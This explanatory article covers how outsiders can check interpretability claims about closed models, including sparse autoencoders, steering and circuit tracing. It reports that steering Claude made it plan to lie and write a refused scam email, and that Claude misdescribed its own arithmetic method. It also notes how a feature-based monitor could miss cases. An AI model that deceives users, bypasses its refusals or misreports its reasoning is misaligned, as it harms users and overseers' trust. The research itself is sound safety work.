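# Interpretability results on closed AI models and how outsiders can check them

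## What a closed model hides and what counts as a check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this work, often on closed models, which outsiders can use but whose weights and internal activity they cannot inspect. Weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

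Developers publish interpretability findings about their closed models partly as science and partly as evidence about whether the models are safe. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described the long-run aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he gave 2027 as the company's goal for reliably detecting most model problems. He wanted such scans to check a model independently of its training, as a test set does in machine learning. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply by a researcher who once held a similar view, disputes that this work is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Anthropic has begun to cite interpretability evidence in its safety assessments of new Claude models, but outsiders have far less information for weighing that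 evidence than the people who produced it.

### What each side can see

Most programmers reach a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In one OpenAI API, documented in *Create chat completion*, the programmer sends a list of messages and the name of a model, and receives the model's reply. For each token of the reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some interfaces return a few of these probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, programmers reported getting probabilities for up to five candidate tokens from GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error when they asked for more than one. Some other models returned an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the option at all. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must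 Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that they know of no closed model since the early GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives users the full set of probabilities, and of none that gives them internal states.

Even the text shows the model less directly than it seems to. A hidden system prompt may precede the user's message, filters may change the reply, and the product may run a web search or unseen reasoning before replying. A user who observes some behaviour therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the language model or from the software around it, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. The model behind a name can also change. They cite a prime-number recognition test on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

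*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a closed model's developer has and its users lack: the trained weights, the training configuration, the data, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to compare a model's internal activity before and after a stage of training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has more access than a closed model's users but less than its developer.

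| | User of a closed model | User of an open-weight model | Developer of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Sometimes, for a few tokens | All | All |
| Activations (defined below) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and earlier checkpoints | No | For a few models | Yes |
| System prompt, filters and other software around the model | Rarely | The user chooses them | Yes |

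Outside auditors can have partial access to a model, and the literature names the levels of access by colour. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs, grey-box access adds limited access to the internals, such as some activations, and white-box access covers the weights and everything computed from them. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A developer could therefore let outsiders check a claim about activations without giving them the weights. However, papers define the colour terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for a business that has the logs and system prompts of a model it deploys but cannot see the internals, so a "grey-box review" may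 or may not include an analysis of activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend on the techniques the tester uses. Yet black-box access is mostly what outsiders get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often have only API access, and the developer decides whether to grant even that.

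### Activations, features and steering

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then reads from that list, computes something, and adds the result back in. Some of these results carry information from other tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In a large model, it can be tens of thousands of numbers long. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input and exist only while the model runs.

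A toy case shows what researchers do with them. Suppose that a model's residual stream has only three numbers, and that at the last token of some sentence, after some layer, the activation is

h = (2, 7, 3).

Taken singly, the numbers are hard to read. Now suppose that two directions keep turning up in this model's activations: d₁ = (1, 2, 0) when the text is in French, and d₂ = (0, 1, 1) when it mentions a bridge. Then

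(2, 7, 3) = 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1),

and the activation looks like that of a French sentence about a bridge. The middle number, 7, contains 4 from the French direction and 3 from the bridge direction, so a researcher who watched that number alone would see it respond to two unrelated things. Three-number space has room for at most three directions at right angles to one another. Real models appear to represent many more concepts than their activations have numbers, which forces some of the directions to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory of this crowding, known as superposition.

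In the toy case the two directions came for free. In a real model nobody knows them beforehand, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that extracted features from the closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, set out the standard form. An encoder computes a strength f for every direction in the dictionary by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths, with b as a learned constant:

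ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. This penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given token, which is what "sparse" means here. In the toy case, the encoder's task is simple because the first number of h gives the strength of d₁ and the third gives the strength of d₂.

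Each direction in the dictionary is a feature (OpenAI's papers call it a latent). Its label is usually a guess, by a person or another model, at what the text that activates it most strongly has in common. The reconstruction is seldom exact. If the activation had been (2, 8, 3), the same encoder would have rebuilt it as (2, 7, 3), leaving a remainder of (0, 1, 0). Anyone who studied only the features would have missed whatever the model does with that remainder.

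Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, gives the usual formula, h_new = h + α·d, where α sets the size of the push. With α = 4 along the French direction, the toy activation becomes

(2, 7, 3) + 4 × (1, 2, 0) = (6, 15, 3),

and every later layer computes from the altered list. With α = −2 it becomes (0, 3, 3), which is the bridge direction and nothing else. If the first change makes the model write more French and the second makes it stop, the researcher has learned something that no list of activating texts could supply, namely that the direction influences the output and does not merely accompany French input.

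The two kinds of evidence support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires that the activation improve predictions of some property of the input. A claim near the top requires an intervention, such as steering, that changes behaviour through the pathway the researchers propose. The highest level requires that the whole account predict results it was not fitted to. All six levels concern activations, so an outsider with an API, who receives text and perhaps a few probabilities, cannot directly establish even a claim at the lowest level.

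### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a developer trains an SAE on its closed model, finds a feature that is active on text about lying, and reports that steering along it makes the model produce false statements. The paper claims that SAEs and steering, as methods, find directions that have an effect in the model. Often it also claims that language models in general tend to form such a direction. Finally, it claims that the version of the closed model the developer studied has this direction and responds to it as described. A paper can make all three claims within a few paragraphs, and readers easily take support for one as support for the others.

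Outsiders can usually respond with an open-model replication, which repeats the study's method on a different, open-weight model. This gives direct evidence about the method and can seriously undermine claims about it. In a 2026 experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues deliberately crippled SAEs by freezing part of each at its random starting values or keeping its directions close to them. In one common test, a language model must predict from a feature's description where the feature will be active. The crippled SAEs scored 0.87 on this test, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, whether the model it was trained on is closed or open. Other tests do distinguish crippled SAEs from trained ones. When Makelov and colleagues used features to control one well-understood behaviour of GPT-2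 small, an old open-weight model, an SAE with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

Open-weight models also provide direct evidence for or against the claim about language models in general, because each one is another case. If a lying direction appears in several model families, trained by different companies on different data, it is probably not a quirk of one developer's training method. If it appears in only some of them, the claim should be narrower.

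The same replication on an open-weight model is only indirect evidence about the closed model. It can make the developer's report more or less plausible, but how much it should count depends on how similar the two models are internally. Michaelov and colleagues point to research in which a model's internal state changed abruptly although its makers had only added more training data from similar sources. If one model can change that much during its own training, the assumption that models from different companies are similar is weak. A failed replication is also hard to interpret. The open-weight model may be too small to have formed the direction, or the outsiders may not have matched the original set-up, which the developer may have described only in part. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on certain plots because the model is proprietary.

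Reproduction means repeating a study on the same model with the same materials. It directly tests whether a developer reported its own model correctly. It requires access to the activations of the right version of the closed model, the original prompts and, for work with SAEs, the original dictionary. The features that an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary and on its random starting values, as Shi and colleagues document, so a new SAE trained on the same activations might find different features. Michaelov and colleagues ask whether each kind of model is sufficient for research on internal mechanisms, and answer "No" for closed models and "Sometimes" for open-weight ones. Open weights are not always enough because some questions, such as how a mechanism arose, also require the training data or checkpoints.

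An outsider can still test what a claim implies about behaviour. If the developer reports that its model asserts falsehoods in a certain situation without any steering, a user can set up that situation and check whether it does. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to prove that a behaviour exists. Observing the behaviour would not confirm the developer's explanation of what happens inside the model, because many different mechanisms could produce the same sentences and an outsider cannot run the steering half of the experiment.

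Outsiders also lose the ability to test a closed model's behaviour when its developer retires it, because they cannot keep a copy. OpenAI has published findings about the internals of GPT-4o. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 version and 14 January 2027 for the two later versions. Once all three are shut down, an outsider who doubts the findings will need OpenAI's help even to ask the model a question.

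## Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic researchers showed in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable features in a transformer with a single layer. Commercial models are much larger, and nobody knew whether the method would work on them. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same version that Anthropic's customers were using. On 6 June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

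### The dictionaries and what they leave out

Both groups trained their SAEs on the residual stream, but with different objectives. Anthropic used the standard objective from the first section, which adds a penalty on the features' total strength to the reconstruction error, and set the penalty's weight λ to 5.

OpenAI dropped the penalty. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. Training then minimises the error alone:

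‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ = b + the sum of f_i d_i over the k strongest features.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty on strength with TopK for two reasons. The penalty pushes every strength towards zero, so the SAE systematically underestimates the strengths of features that belong in the sum. TopK avoids this, and it lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. However, it gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is at that point.

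Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead features, which Anthropic and OpenAI both defined as features that stay at zero over 10 million tokens. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of features were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. OpenAI found up to 90% dead in tests without countermeasures. It reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that made dead features account for some of the remaining error.

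| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied | Middle | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Features in the dictionary | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 (three SAEs) | 16 million (largest SAE) |
| Dead features | About 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |
| Active features per token | Fewer than 300 on average | Fixed at k |
| Reported reconstruction | At least 65% of the variance in activations | Predictions as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

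The two reconstruction figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of the variation in activations that the features reproduce. Up to 35% is missing, and the figure doesn't show how much that affects Claude's output. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-4 by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while it ran and testing how much worse it predicted text. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation.

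On the more common "loss recovered" measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. This measure compares how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with how much it rises when the activations are set to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust it because zeroing the residual stream harms a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. A high "loss recovered" score in an SAE paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

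The missing part includes whole concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought the features they had found were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature with their method would take more computation than training Claude had. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a frontier model may need billions or trillions of features.

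Failing to find a feature for a dangerous concept is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept, because the model can represent it by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

Many of the features OpenAI found were hard to interpret. Some were active with no clear pattern, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Gao and colleagues describe how a plausible label can mislead. One feature in earlier work was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an automated test, even though it also fits a great deal of text where the feature is inactive.

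### Evidence that features affect the output

For four features with straightforward meanings, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the concept was present when the feature was active, and that changing the feature changed Claude's behaviour to match. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they confirmed that it was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

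"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested the influence of the Golden Gate Bridge feature by clamping it, a form of steering that holds a feature's strength at a chosen value. With the feature held at ten times its highest value in the paper's data, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

Tests of a feature for errors in code did more to rule out other explanations. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. An accidental correlation between the feature and buggy code would not explain effects in both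 directions.

The features that drew most attention concerned deception, power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour. When researchers set a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. When they set a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. These experiments show that the features can produce the behaviour when researchers push them far beyond their usual range, but not that Claude relies on the same features when it deceives someone unprompted. Templeton and colleagues similarly noted that a model can represent lies without lying, and that they had shown only that many features were "plausibly" useful for safety.

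They also removed features at their natural strengths, which gives better evidence about ordinary operation. In one test Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off active features one at a time and measured the effect on its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five most influential features represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a list of the most active features would probably have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

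There is less causal evidence for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues ran their main removal test on GPT-2 small. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single number from the residual stream. They listed steering among the applications that still needed study.

### The public demonstration

In the week of the Claude paper, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

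Visitors could put their own questions to the model, which made this a better test than transcripts chosen by Anthropic. They could confirm that Anthropic could make a working chatbot fixate on one subject across many kinds of request, but not how it did so. Anthropic said it had changed the model's internal activations directly, without a hidden prompt or fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Visitors saw only the replies, though, and a prompt telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge could have produced much the same ones. They also could not check whether the change was confined to one feature, or try a different feature to see whether its label was right.

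Outsiders can do all of this on open-weight models. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* repeated the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, using features for the Eiffel Tower. Published SAEs for the model contained candidate features in every layer they covered. Steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The best strength was around half the typical size of the layer's activations, and it was hard to find one value that suited different prompts. Steering several Eiffel Tower features together was barely better than steering one. Clamping worked better than adding a fixed amount, which agrees with Anthropic's choice of method but conflicts with results on Google's Gemma models. The replication supports the general claim that SAE features can steer language models. It also showed that steering is fragile, which visitors to Anthropic's website had no way to measure.

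### Looking for the same features elsewhere

Several groups have published dictionaries of features for open-weight models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers its Gemma 2 models, Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a website where anyone can search for a feature by its description and turn it up or down with a slider.

Such tools make it easy to find features whose labels resemble Anthropic's. A shared label is limited evidence that two models represent something in the same way, because the label is a guess and each model has its own space of activations. Comparisons within a family of models can mislead too. Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with positive results. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different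 Features*, learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, which determines an SAE's initial values. They think the matches probably depend on the shared seed.

Paulo and Belrose tested how much the seed matters by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same component of Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of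 at least 0.7 in both cases.

Only 42% of the features passed. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Some of the unmatched features had sensible labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A sensible label therefore does not guarantee that a second training run would produce the same feature.

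It is uncertain how far this applies to the two closed models. SAEs with a penalty on feature strength, like Anthropic's, were more stable than TopK SAEs, like OpenAI's, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90% with smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty. Both findings favour the Claude results. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest was about 250 times the size of the one on Llama 3 8B. Only Anthropic could run the obvious test, which is to train a second dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet from a new seed and look for the bridge feature.

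More recent work makes the instability look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. Together, however, they covered regions of activation space that recurred across seeds, so they were not just noise.

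The three-number example from the first section shows how that can happen. The activation (2, 7, 3) equals 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1), where the two directions stand for French and bridges. It also equals 2 × (1, 3, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). Both pairs of directions span the same plane, so two SAEs could learn the same plane but different feature directions within it. A researcher who relies on one named direction is more exposed to this problem than one who relies on the whole plane.

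### Plausible features in untrained models

Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs scored almost as well as properly trained ones even though their dictionaries were randomized. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also ran the trained models on inputs in which they replaced every token with fresh random noise, which left nothing consistent to find.

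Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted words really activated the feature. In the smallest models, features from the trained version scored clearly higher than those from the randomised version. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the two versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

The likely reason is that text itself has structure, some of which remains after a random network processes it. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and a model can have one without learning anything. Heap and colleagues found that features from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The automated scores did not reflect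 this difference.

Some of the evidence about Claude consisted of such scores. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret. The comparison with neurons is fair, but high average scores do not show that the features reflect what Claude learned. The code-error feature is much stronger evidence, because it responded to different kinds of error in different programming languages and changed Claude's answers in the expected direction.

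A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a related defence and endorsed a response by Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already trained SAEs on random weights in 2023, and that SAEs trained on real models find some features that those trained on random weights do not. Heap and colleagues acknowledge the 2023 result, in which automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, but they found that this separation can disappear in larger models.

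### Are the features useful?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions for Anthropic's next SAE paper about two weeks before it appeared. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that the paper had fulfilled three of them and missed seven, including a competitive demonstration of finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He called the experiments "brilliant" but complained that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples without showing that SAEs beat existing methods at any practical task. He had begun to wonder whether the research agenda was partly "safety washing".

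Some commenters thought this too harsh. One argued that testing whether the method worked on large models at all was important, and that independent researchers could not run that test, though they could run many of the missing experiments. Another asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had started from features they happened to find and then shown what those features did. He wanted them to start from a list of desired changes, make those changes with SAEs, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other established methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE needs so much computation before it can be used.

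The venture capital firm a16z told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem in AI. Casper blamed this partly on how Anthropic presented its interpretability work. Commenters blamed a16z, since Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to be done. Casper accepted the point as "basically fair" but still thought that broad claims about interpretable features encouraged the misunderstanding.

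One commenter used example texts that Anthropic had published to check a feature labelled as concerning advanced AI becoming uncontrollable. Some of the texts that activated the feature only weakly were plainly about that subject, so a monitor that raised an alarm only at high activation would miss such cases. This modest check needed no access to Claude, and it bears directly on a proposal to use features for safety monitoring. Anthropic moved towards more systematic testing in October 2024 with *Evaluating feature steering*, which described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative and used reducing social bias as a test case.

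Google DeepMind's interpretability team carried out the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. A common alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs performed worse than linear probes and simple steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate. He says SAEs did well when researchers wanted hypotheses because they did not know what was going on inside a model.

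In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues had built directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find SAE features, and most of these directions failed to steer Claude as intended. This result is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to conflict. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their result applied to cases with very few examples, which is where a ready-made dictionary should help most. Someone with a large labelled dataset for a known concept has less need of one.

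In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much an individual feature means. Korznikov and colleagues' results are evidence against trusting a dictionary just because its labels score well, while those of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the features that recur across seeds account for most of what a dictionary does. Neither result supports the early hope that a dictionary could list all of a model's concepts, and Paulo and Belrose had already proposed treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Under Nanda's distinction, SAEs have a narrower use, which is to suggest explanations that researchers then test by other means. OpenAI used an SAE this way on GPT-4o, to look for what had changed inside a model that had begun to misbehave after further training.

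## Circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features describes a model's activations at one layer, but it does not show how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following this process. A circuit here is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

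### From a transcoder to a tested graph

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with many simple units called neurons. Circuit tracing starts with a transcoder, a network that researchers train to imitate MLPs. It predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to find circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, because an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, which makes circuits built from SAE features very large or hard to disentangle.

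Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of the features there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is the encoder and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

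ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a₁ + D(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the MLP's real output, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for each feature i of

λ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i).

Here d_i is the vector formed by joining all the directions the feature writes, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The function tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger. In Anthropic's earlier SAEs, the penalty kept growing as a feature became stronger. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

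The researchers then build a replacement model by replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and leaving attention unchanged. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

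To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt by adding back whatever the transcoder missed at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors that keep activations within range. These changes guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works in the same way as the original.

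From the corrected version the researchers compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for the parts the transcoder missed. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

which is the strength of the source multiplied by a fixed connection between the two. Because the other nonlinear parts are frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from an error node. Its input is 4, and without the Texas feature it would be 1.

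A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. An algorithm scales the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1. If A now stands for the table of scaled edges, the sum

A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings it typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain. Researchers label these and sort features with similar roles into groups by hand, since Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that was good enough.

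The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features mostly unaffected. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

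Some of these tests are not fully independent of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues held the edited activations in place up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They also usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They therefore gave most weight to changes in what Claude wrote, which don't have the first problem.

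### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In one rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They computed a graph for the word "rabbit" and traced it back to the newline token between the two lines. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

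They tested this by editing features at the newline. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led to "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, Claude ended the line with "green". The same edit at other token positions had no effect.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". This is stronger evidence of planning than finding a rhyme at the newline, because a model could store a rhyme early and not use it until the last word.

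The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how well Claude writes towards a word that someone else has supplied. Without injection, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for planned words in the other poems or Claude does not always plan.

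### Adding 36 and 59 by two routes

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The features for sums near 92 and sums ending in 5 together produced the answer, 95.

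Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed parts of each path. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the approximate features on the inputs weakened the approximate path but did not affect the last-digit path. The interventions therefore support the claim that there are two largely separate paths better than they support any detailed account of how each one works.

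The lookup feature was also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A model can predict the citation's year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the feature's label, because the researchers had chosen the label from simple sums and it correctly predicted an effect in citations.

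When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude had no insight into its own method. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a different process.

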